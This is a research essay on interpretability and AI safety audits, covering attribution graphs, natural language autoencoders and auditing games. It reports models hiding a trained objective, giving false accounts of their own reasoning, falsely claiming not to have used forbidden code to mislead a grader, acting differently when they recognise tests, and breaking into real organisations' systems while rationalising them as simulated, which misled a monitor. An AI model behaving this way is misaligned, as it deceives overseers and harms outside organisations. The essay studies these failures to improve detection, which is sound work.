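When asked how it had got 95, Haiku replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The team made a graph for this longer conversation and found the same parallel paths. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. If so, the mismatch is not evidence of an attempt to deceive. It does show that a model can give a fluent, plausible but wrong account of its own computation, which is a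 problem for any check that relies on written reasoning.

Haiku wrote that explanation after giving its answer, but reasoning written before an answer can also be unreliable. In another experiment, the team gave Claude a hard mathematics problem with an incorrect hint, and found that the model worked backwards from the hint to invent intermediate steps that led to it.

The description of addition may partly reflect the tool rather than the model. The *Circuits Research Landscape*, a joint post published in August 2025 by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations, cites evidence from other researchers that transformers arrange numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs instead show many separate lookup features, perhaps because transcoders break up smooth structures like the helix. Each graph also explains only how a model adds two particular numbers,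 so researchers have to compare many graphs to find the general procedure.

### How much the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues selected all of these examples from their successes. They estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

The replacement model is also only approximate. Without error terms, the best transcoder for a smaller 18-layer research model reproduced that model's most likely next token 50% of the time. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Ameisen and colleagues gave no such figure for Haiku, but the reconstruction error was higher for Haiku (21.7%) than for the smaller model (11.5%). In the graph for one disguised request for malicious software, almost every node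 on the disguised text was an error term, and the team could not trace why Haiku refused.

The team also compared one feature's influence on another in the graphs with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model. The rank correlation was 0.72, which makes the graphs a good source of hypotheses about individual connections. They are less reliable over longer distances, because differences between the replacement model and the real model grew considerably from layer to layer.

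Labour is another constraint. A trained researcher can often spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, but needs more time for tests. According to Anthropic's summary, the work takes a few hours even for prompts of only tens of words. At one to two hours each, a thousand graphs would take one full-time researcher between six months and a year, before any testing.

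Lindsey and colleagues thought the method might catch a safety problem by luck, but they saw "a very significant likelihood" that it would miss the computation that mattered. A clean result would therefore be only weak evidence that a model was safe. The method fell well short of the audits Olah had described in 2019.

### Explaining where heads attend

Freezing attention creates a more basic gap. One test passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt", and Haiku completes it with "Sally". The graph shows that this "Sally" came from the earlier one, but not why the heads attended there. Finding where to attend is the main function of an induction head, and Anthropic had explained how heads do this in a two-layer model in 2021.

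Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap four months later. If the vectors for the current token and an earlier one are each written as a sum of features, the head's attention score splits into pairs:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j \left(u_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, v_j\right) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

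Here u_i and v_j are the directions of features on the current and earlier tokens, and a_i and b_j are their activations. The largest terms show which pairs of features made the head attend.

For "Aunt Sally", the heads matched names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the team kept a small share of the heads from matching the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", Haiku stopped repeating the name and suggested common names for aunts instead.

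When asked whether a banana is yellow, Haiku seemed to rely on two groups of heads, one that attended strongly when the colour and the fruit matched and another that did so when they clashed. The team had expected it to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the question. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads also helped to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

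For this extension, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream so that they could track which heads carried each influence. But this meant that influences through MLP layers were no longer linear and might hold only for the prompt in question. Some steps also remained hidden in error terms. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the team found features marking the correct answer but could not fully trace how Haiku arrived at 1945.

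Individual heads turned out to be complicated too. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) described a viewer for attention heads and used it to study several in Haiku. One head had three unrelated jobs: linking the two tokens of a year, linking the parts of long words, and linking one line break to an earlier one. It attended strongly for years from 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones, a cutoff that none of the features had revealed. Another head seemed to pick out a city that did not belong in a list for a given country, and did so in 98% of 185 artificial sentences, but its behaviour on ordinary text was much harder to describe. A rule found on carefully chosen prompts may therefore cover only part of what a head does.

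Researchers outside Anthropic have tried other approaches. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained a sparse replacement for the attention layers. Their group at Fudan University combined it with transcoders, and Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced that anyone could use the combined method to make graphs of a small Qwen model, including one for the Dallas prompt. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, traces the signals that cause attention using a single run of the original model. Because this method needs no replacement, it avoids the question of whether a replacement works like the original.

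### Open tools and replications

Other groups could test the method because Anthropic helped make it public. Its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a free library that participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme had built with Decode Research. People could also make graphs on the website Neuronpedia without installing anything, and by August they had made more than 7,000.

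The joint post reported replications by Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. Google's small Gemma 2 model also used Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin, though it used shortcuts too. A Llama model with a billion parameters had features marking where clauses end, and changing them altered how it continued ambiguous sentences. Goodfire studied how GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. It found sensible features, but also one that promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task.

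These results show that the method works beyond Anthropic's models, though mostly on small ones with simpler behaviour. Training cross-layer transcoders is demanding, since storing the activations for a billion tokens from every layer of that Llama model would take more than 130 terabytes. Researchers can use a smaller rolling store instead. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides another open library for training these transcoders.

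Improvements to the transcoders have been modest. The replacement score, a common measure, is the share of the prompt's influence on the output that does not pass through error terms. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) let the number of active features vary between layers and raised this score by 0.04 over a version with a fixed number per layer.

It is also unclear whether a higher score means a better replacement. When the groups behind the joint post trained GPT-2's transcoders further to make the whole replacement behave more like the original, its outputs moved closer to the original's, but its score fell from 0.723 to 0.705. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that a replacement should be judged by how well it works as a whole, and that many transcoder features are really single neurons. This fits the evidence from Cammarata and his colleagues that neurons are easier to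 interpret than most researchers had thought. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders did substantially better than neurons on their measures, but also said that researchers could build useful graphs from neurons.

### Automating the reading of graphs

Even with better transcoders, people would still have to interpret the graphs. Grouping features is especially laborious because they are often narrower than the concept a researcher has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. They also tried grouping features automatically, but no method handled every case they needed.

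The joint post listed automation as an open question. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, proposed showing the model several related prompts and using each feature's responses to work out its role. According to *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, an account of the same project, the idea came after several days of annotating activations by hand. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extended the graphs to a version of Gemma that also takes images, still relied on human experts to derive the final circuits.

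## Interpretability in safety audits of Claude

Before Anthropic releases a Claude model, its researchers audit the model for dangerous tendencies. They mostly study its behaviour, using other AI systems to put it through many simulated situations and then reviewing what it writes and does. Since 2025 they have also examined its activations. Any tool is useful in an audit if it exposes a problem that behavioural tests missed, or explains a known problem well enough for someone to fix it. It doesn't have to give a complete account of the model's computations, which attribution graphs failed to provide.

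### The 2025 auditing game

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published a larger version of the auditing game that the Clarity team had played with image networks. The model being audited was a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective of doing whatever it believed a reward model would score highly.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two stages of training. The first trained the model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of the reward models used in RLHF. The study listed 52 things that all reward models supposedly prefer, from recipes that include chocolate to answers that don't recommend seeing a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so. The model then exploited the other five too, which suggests it had learned the general aim of exploiting reward models' preferences,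 not just the 47 behaviors it was trained on.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how four human teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal it, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only chat with the model and did not find the objective.

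The fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights, so this result doesn't isolate the benefit of white-box methods. Later experiments suggest that the data mattered a great deal. When Anthropic had AI agents play the game, the agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same documents as the model and failed with one trained on text that left those documents out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the concern that the SAE had been working as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents. That would still help a developer, who has the training data, but only if particular documents caused the problem.

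Lindsey and colleagues also made attribution graphs of this model in their 2025 study of Haiku. They found that features for the biases of reward models were active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, before the model had written anything. When someone asked for a poem, these features helped to produce a final verse about the poem itself, which reward models favour according to the fictional study. Suppressing the features removed the verse. This is good evidence that the features influenced the behaviour, and it suggests that training had attached the objective to the assistant character in general. The researchers already knew the objective, so they were using the graphs to explain it rather than to discover it.

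Marks told VentureBeat at the time that Anthropic could probably catch a hidden objective whenever one occurred, but he warned that this might not remain true. The game gave limited support for his claim because it involved only one model and the winning teams knew there was something to find.

A year later, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test, *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation, that the models did not confess to when asked. They then gave an AI agent different sets of tools and compared how often it identified the behaviour. White-box tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, particularly those that had another model write a wide variety of prompts. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help the agent, possibly because it interpreted their output poorly.

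### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The models in these games had known flaws, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, seemed almost too well behaved in its audit. In the automated tests, it did something misaligned less than 1% of the time, compared with about 11% for Claude Sonnet 4. But in about 13% of test conversations, it remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Either training had improved its conduct, or it had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them.

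Reading more transcripts could not settle this, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The interpretability researchers therefore looked for internal representations of being tested. They compared activations on text that resembled a test with activations on text that resembled ordinary use, which gave them a direction v. They then subtracted some of that direction from the model's activations h while it went through the tests again:

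$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{test}} - \bar{h}_{\text{ordinary}}, \qquad h' = h - \alpha v$$

Here the bars denote averages and α sets the strength of the change. The researchers made this change along several such directions, and also along random ones for comparison, because any disturbance to a model's activations may make it behave worse.

| Model and change | Rate of misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, unchanged | Under 1% |
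| Sonnet 4.5, random directions, average | 2% |
| Sonnet 4.5, random direction with the largest effect | 5% |
| Sonnet 4.5, test-awareness direction with the largest effect | 8% |
| Sonnet 4, unchanged | About 11% |

The 8% is higher than the figure for any of the random directions, so general damage to the model probably doesn't fully explain it. Recognising tests seems to have accounted for some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour, but probably not all of it, because even the worst result was better than Sonnet 4's.

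The rise from under 1% to 8% is weaker evidence than it appears. The 8% comes from the most effective of several directions, and a random direction reached 5%. The direction may also represent more than the model's sense that it is being tested. Text that looks like a test often looks contrived or suspicious, and a model less able to notice something suspicious might cooperate with a harmful request for that reason alone. The experiment also doesn't measure how Sonnet 4.5 behaves when it has good reason to think a situation is real.

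Even so, this is one of the best examples of interpretability giving an audit something that behavioural testing could not. The model's remarks had raised the suspicion, and the white-box experiment tested whether it mattered. Anthropic relied on such work again when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a passage that Upstox quotes, the company listed its "complementary use of interpretability tools" among its reasons for thinking that evaluation awareness was not hiding important problems.

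### Natural language autoencoders

By then Anthropic had a new tool for reading activations, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026. An NLA describes an activation in ordinary sentences, whereas an SAE gives a list of unlabelled features. It consists of two altered copies of the model under study.

1. The verbaliser takes an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.

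2. The reconstructor reads only this description and tries to produce the original activation.

3. Training compares the two activations. It adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the difference, and uses reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to a small difference.

If h is the activation, z the description and AR(z) the reconstruction, training minimises the average squared distance between them, and the fraction of variance explained (FVE) measures how well it succeeds:

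$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2, \qquad \text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

A perfect FVE is 1, and always guessing the average activation would give 0. The NLAs in the study scored between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, the description does not capture 30% of the variation between activations.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. When the team started from unaltered copies, the verbaliser wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a text. The descriptions thus began as imitations of another model's guesses. This initial training alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

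The researchers checked for a private code in the descriptions by paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The team also tested whether the descriptions were related to the model's behaviour. At the end of the first line of the carrot couplet, the NLA for Opus 4.6 mentioned a rabbit, as Lindsey and colleagues' work on Haiku would predict. The team changed the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. Opus then ended the poem with "mouse" or "house" instead, but only about half the time, and some of the poems were odd.

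### What NLAs added to the audit of Opus 4.6

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or other languages. In one such conversation, NLA descriptions mentioned Russian before the user mentioned vodka, the only plausible clue to that language, and well before the model began to reply. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but not the answers, and they found such examples when they searched.

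In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool that Opus had to use so that it returned 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA suggested that Opus had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result, although the omission might look like deception. An attribution graph supported this explanation. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the question, and they influenced the answer more than the tool's output did.

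A third case comes from the later audit of Claude Mythos Preview. The model used macros in a piece of code after being told not to, then added a line stating that it had used none. According to the NLA, it was thinking about how to mislead a grader, although its written output never mentioned one.

All three investigations began with behaviour that people could already see. Interpretability suggested a cause, and in the first case this led the team to the faulty data. That is useful to a developer, and Olah could not point to any comparable fix in 2021. But the tools did not reveal any misbehaviour that was absent from the transcripts in any of the three cases.

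Unspoken evaluation awareness, by definition, does not appear in the transcript. To measure it, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as aware if the description of even one token referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the NLA indicated awareness in 16% of tests for destructive actions during coding, although Opus never mentioned it. The NLA also indicated awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations with users.

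Nobody can check these figures against what the model believed, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect that belief. They rewrote test questions to look more like real requests, and the measure fell or stayed the same in all 11 tests, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. They also pushed the model's activations towards and away from a direction that represents being tested, as in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, and the measure rose and fell accordingly.

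The measure probably tracks something related to awareness, but its absolute level means little. If each of the 50 descriptions of a response had a one in a thousand chance of wrongly mentioning a test, independently of the others, about 5% of responses would count as aware from false alarms alone. The measure can also miss awareness. In a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the NLA indicated awareness less often than the model openly expressed it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare tests or conditions.

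### Auditing with an NLA

For a more demanding test, the team reused the model from the 2025 auditing game. An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the objective behind the model's odd behaviour, and the researchers varied which tools the agent had. Neither the NLA nor the SAE had been trained on the invented documents.

Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the NLA to the response, and read that this was a known bias of reward models. SAEs revealed features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

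This is the best evidence so far that a white-box tool can reveal a hidden motive without help from the training data, but the success rate is still low, at 12% per attempt. If attempts were independent, ten would give about a 72% chance of at least one correct report, which the auditor would then have to recognise among several incorrect ones.

The researchers also had an advantage in choosing which layer to train the NLA on. They picked one just before the middle of the model because Lindsey and colleagues had already found a feature for reward-model bias there. The output of NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model included specific habits but never reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose, and might be falsely reassured if an NLA trained on the wrong one revealed no problem.

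When the agents could search the original pretraining text, they often found the invented study almost immediately by looking for "reward model", and the NLA added nothing. The NLA did help when they had all the training data, because they then tended to search data from the later stages and miss the study.

### Plausible explanations that are false

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. In the poetry example, the NLA quoted lines that were not in the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. The error rate stayed roughly constant throughout training, so more training of the same kind may not fix the problem.

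Auditors care most about statements describing the model's thinking, but readers can't check these against the text, as they can with an invented quotation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more likely to be true when they recurred over several tokens. Deleting true claims also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to settle individual cases. The researchers had to test all these rules on claims about the text, and assumed that the rules also held for claims about the model's thinking.

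An NLA is itself a large language model, and nobody can trace which part of an activation led it to write a particular sentence. It could infer a break-in from an activation about locked doors and passwords, then describe an intention that the activation did not contain. A linear probe or an SAE has less capacity to invent things. NLAs are much easier to use, but they lack some of what made mechanistic interpretability attractive as a check. They describe what is in an activation without explaining how the model computes with it.

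The computation NLAs require also limits their use. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every token it examines, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run one on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Auditors therefore have to choose which parts of a long task to examine.

### The 2026 incidents

Anthropic soon had very long transcripts to investigate. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth case. Each time, the model was told that it was in an exercise without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

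Anthropic at first described these mainly as operational failures, because Claude's written reasoning often called the real internet a simulation. On September 9 the company revised that judgement, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It now thought the models had shown recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning they interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue the task.

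A model had given an innocent explanation for harmful actions, and investigators wanted to know whether the explanation matched its internal state. This was close to the problem that interpretability was meant to solve. The investigators concentrated on Claude Mythos 5, whose behaviour worried them most. They used NLAs and a simpler tool called the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a particular word.

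The template lens found signs of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences. The NLA indicated that the environment was real during 44 of the 234 actions (19%) for which the written reasoning described it as simulated. Investigators also asked Mythos 5 about its actions, and 4% of the 2,430 answers in which it said they were harmless produced consistent NLA descriptions of rationalisation.

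Anthropic considered these results only weakly suggestive. An NLA description such as "building a justification for continuing" might simply describe an answer in which the model was arguing that it could continue. The 19% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often an NLA would produce the same claim about an environment that really was simulated. The evidence was slightly better for another model, an internal research version of Claude. The NLA showed consistent signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers in which that model said it would not attack a real target but carried on anyway. It showed no reliable signs in answers where the model decided to stop.

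Behavioural experiments produced much larger effects. When investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement for about 1% of them. At one decision point, extra evidence that the system was real raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 acknowledged that it might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model took the harmful action in about 45% of replays with or without the extra evidence. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time, instead of 13%, when investigators told it that the operators would not see the answer.

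Anthropic's researchers said that they trusted written reasoning and follow-up answers most because they had the most experience interpreting them. That is understandable but uncomfortable, since trusting the written reasoning was the mistake they had made in July. The reasoning also misled one of the company's automated monitors, which flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's claims about a simulation. With the reasoning removed, the same monitor flagged about half. A check can therefore avoid being misled by a model's account of itself without examining the model's internals.

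Researchers also ran training experiments to find the cause. Anthropic had omitted some early exercises in respecting boundaries from Mythos 5's training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. When researchers trained a version with a broader set of such exercises, its median score for biased reasoning was 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4 for Mythos 5. The company concluded that omitting the exercises had been a mistake.

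Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no legitimate solution. Better interpretability tools would not necessarily have helped, because they show only activations from situations that someone has thought to test.

### Whether newer models improved or recognised the test

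After the incidents, Anthropic simulated them and tested newer models in the simulations. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear how they would act if they thought it was real.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a separate evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagreed about whether newer models behaved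 better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being evaluated.

In Anthropic's own simulations, the newer models concluded less often than Mythos 5 that the situation was fake. This is some evidence for the training explanation, but it is based on what the models wrote, and the work on Opus 4.6 suggests that a model can recognise a test without saying so. A year after the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, white-box methods had made this unspoken awareness easier to detect, but it was still unclear how much of a model's good behaviour depended on it.

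### METR's review of the risk report

In its *Risk Report*, completed in August 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. The report gives several reasons, including that the models probably lack strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely given the company's audits. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

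METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of this argument in October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

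The review was fairly lightweight, since METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not examine the models itself. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication, though METR says that the company removed nothing and that METR's conclusions did not change. The verdict covers Anthropic's whole case, so it is not a direct judgement on interpretability.

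It still bears on the reason Anthropic gave in 2023 for funding the research: to distinguish well-behaved models from ones that only appeared to be. If limited capabilities are the main reason for thinking current models safe, that reason will weaken as the models improve, and the company will depend more on its ability to detect misalignment. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples the company withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

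## The change of research priorities at DeepMind and Anthropic, 2025 and 2026

METR had doubts about an ability that Anthropic had hoped to have by about this time. In April 2025 Amodei wrote that the company aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet that within five to ten years it would reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced AI. Since then, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from trying to explain whole networks.

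### Amodei's goal for 2027

Amodei wanted a check-up that would probably find a wide range of faults in a leading model, including tendencies to lie or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). He expected such formal tests to become a key part of releasing the most capable models.

Amodei was writing a few weeks after Anthropic had published its attribution graphs and the auditing game, and those results made him feel that the field was close to a breakthrough. But he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, and Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, perhaps 3% of the total. He also expected a model to contain millions of circuits, and researchers had traced only a small number, by hand.

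Amodei thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If it did, a diagnostic that arrived between 2030 and 2035 would be several years late, so his plan depended on meeting the earlier goal or gaining time. He argued that controls on chip exports to China could give democracies a one- or two-year lead, and that they could use part of that time to get interpretability ready.

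It is hard to measure how far Anthropic is from the 2027 goal because Amodei did not define "most model problems". Researchers can count what a tool misses only in models whose problems they already know, such as models trained to hide an objective. In a test on one such model, AI agents usually failed to find the hidden objective when they had no access to the training data, even with natural language autoencoders. One hidden objective is a tiny sample, but a tool that usually fails to help agents find it does not yet detect problems reliably.

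### DeepMind's turn to measurable problems

On December 1, 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering. The team would instead work on problems that it thought mattered for making AGI go well and that it could test on existing models. Nanda had helped set the original agenda as a core author of Anthropic's first transformer paper.

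The team was disappointed that ambitious work, including its own, had achieved so little. Sparse autoencoders still left large errors, which showed no sign of going away. Features could be spread across several layers. When researchers remove one component of a model, others may compensate, which makes the experiment understate what the removed component does. The behaviour that worries safety researchers also increasingly comes from agents that write long chains of reasoning and use tools. An attribution graph explains one token, while such an agent may write many thousands in a single task.

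But the models had also become more interesting to study. By 2025 they sometimes exploited flaws in how developers graded them, recognised when they were being tested, or seemed to scheme, which earlier models had not done. Researchers had become better at training models with known faults, so they could check whether a method found those faults.

The team chooses projects by starting with a distant goal, which it calls a North Star, and then picking a proxy task, a test it can run now that should track progress towards that goal. For example, the North Star might be that future models behave the same whether or not they are being tested. A proxy task would be to suppress evaluation awareness in a current model and see how its behaviour changes. More exploratory projects start from curiosity, but the team aims to stop exploring after two weeks and look for a task that would show whether it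 has learned anything.

Google DeepMind's researchers blamed the lack of such tasks for much of the time they lost on sparse autoencoders in 2024. They had spent months improving reconstruction scores without learning whether the features were useful. They found out much faster when they later compared the features with probes.

They also recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, training a probe, and steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations or subtracting one. Researchers should design something more complicated only when these fail. The team's favourite example was Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the best method used a direction derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it.

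The day after the announcement, Nanda said in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the field's pursuit of near-complete understanding had been useless for that audit. He was right about the method, but he overstated the result when he said that Anthropic could now get Sonnet to think it was not being evaluated. Random directions had also increased Sonnet's misbehavior, though by less.

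The DeepMind team acknowledged that success on a proxy task may not carry over to the real goal. A lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching models that write "I should lie now" and still miss a model that deceives people strategically. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways in which the proxy might differ from the real goal. Where only very poor proxies exist, it usually recommends waiting until models are capable enough to provide better ones. Waiting is sensible for most research but risky for research on deception, because the models that would make good test cases may also be the first dangerous ones.

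The shift was less of a rejection than its reception might suggest. Nanda and his colleagues still called ambitious reverse engineering "one bet among several" and could not rule out that it would work with more time. They argued that an additional researcher would probably do more good on practical problems. Whether that is true depends partly on when advanced AI arrives. They wanted their work to be useful within about ten years, and gave particular weight to the possibility that AGI was only two to five years away.

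### Anthropic's update of December 2026

Anthropic's team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. Lindsey wrote that the team had historically focused on a long-term plan to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had also begun to study models' cognition at other levels of abstraction.

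Nanda's team at DeepMind had changed its priorities partly out of disappointment, whereas Lindsey said Anthropic had done so mainly because it increasingly needed interpretability to help it understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and use, and predict how future training would shape a model's alignment.

One reason was that black-box monitoring may be getting worse. If a model can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, a monitor that reads the reasoning has less information. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than the company's earlier models at solving problems this way. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

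Amodei's early argument for combining different checks shows why this matters. Suppose a black-box monitor catches 90% of problems and a white-box monitor catches 30%, and their misses are unrelated. Together they miss 7% of problems, compared with 10% for the black-box monitor alone. If the black-box monitor's catch rate falls to 70%, adding the same white-box monitor reduces the misses from 30% to 21%. The white-box monitor now catches three times as many problems that the black-box monitor misses, without having improved. However, the two monitors together miss about twice as many problems as the black-box monitor originally missed alone.

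Worse black-box monitoring is a good reason to invest in white-box methods, but it is not evidence that they are reliable. Lindsey wrote of the urgency of "improving, evaluating, and deploying" them, which suggests that they still need work. In the investigations of the 2026 security incidents, Anthropic considered the evidence from its white-box tools only weakly suggestive.

Those investigations were another reason for the change. After a model has attacked a real system or tried to hide that it had done something it was told not to do, Anthropic has to find the cause and explain it to the public. Lindsey argued that the answer often depends on what the model was "thinking" or what in its situation drove the decision, which are natural questions for interpretability. Nanda had made the same case a year earlier, saying that if a model put a security flaw into important monitoring code, people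 would not respond properly without rigorous evidence of whether the model was malicious or confused.

The team still does basic science. Alongside monitoring and investigations, it lists research on models' cognition and on generalization, which is how models apply what they learn in training to new situations. Work on features also continued during the year of the shift. Anthropic published a note in May 2026 on predicting which features will steer a model's behaviour, and another in June, from its fellowship programme, on a new kind of sparse autoencoder. The team changed what it puts first and how soon it expects the work to be useful.

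### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models*, published in July 2026, is the clearest example of studying cognition at another level. It draws on global workspace theory from neuroscience, which describes the brain as many specialised systems that work separately and unconsciously but share information through a small common channel. In this theory, people can report whatever enters the channel and reason with it. The paper describes patterns of activity that play a similar role in Claude, but leaves open whether Claude experiences anything.

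They found these patterns by looking for representations that Claude could put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later in the text. The technical paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describes the method.

1. Run the model on a prompt. Calculate how a small change to the residual stream at one layer and token would change the stream at the last layer, for that token and every later one. These slopes form a matrix called the Jacobian.

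2. Average the matrices over many tokens and 1,000 varied prompts. This gives one matrix for each layer.

3. To read an activation from that layer, multiply it by the averaged matrix and then apply the model's own unembedding. The highest-scoring tokens are the reading.

If h is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and W_U is the unembedding matrix, then

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\,\operatorname{norm}(J_\ell\, h_\ell)\big)$$

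where the average covers all prompts, all tokens t and all later tokens t′ (including t itself), and norm is the model's usual rescaling step.

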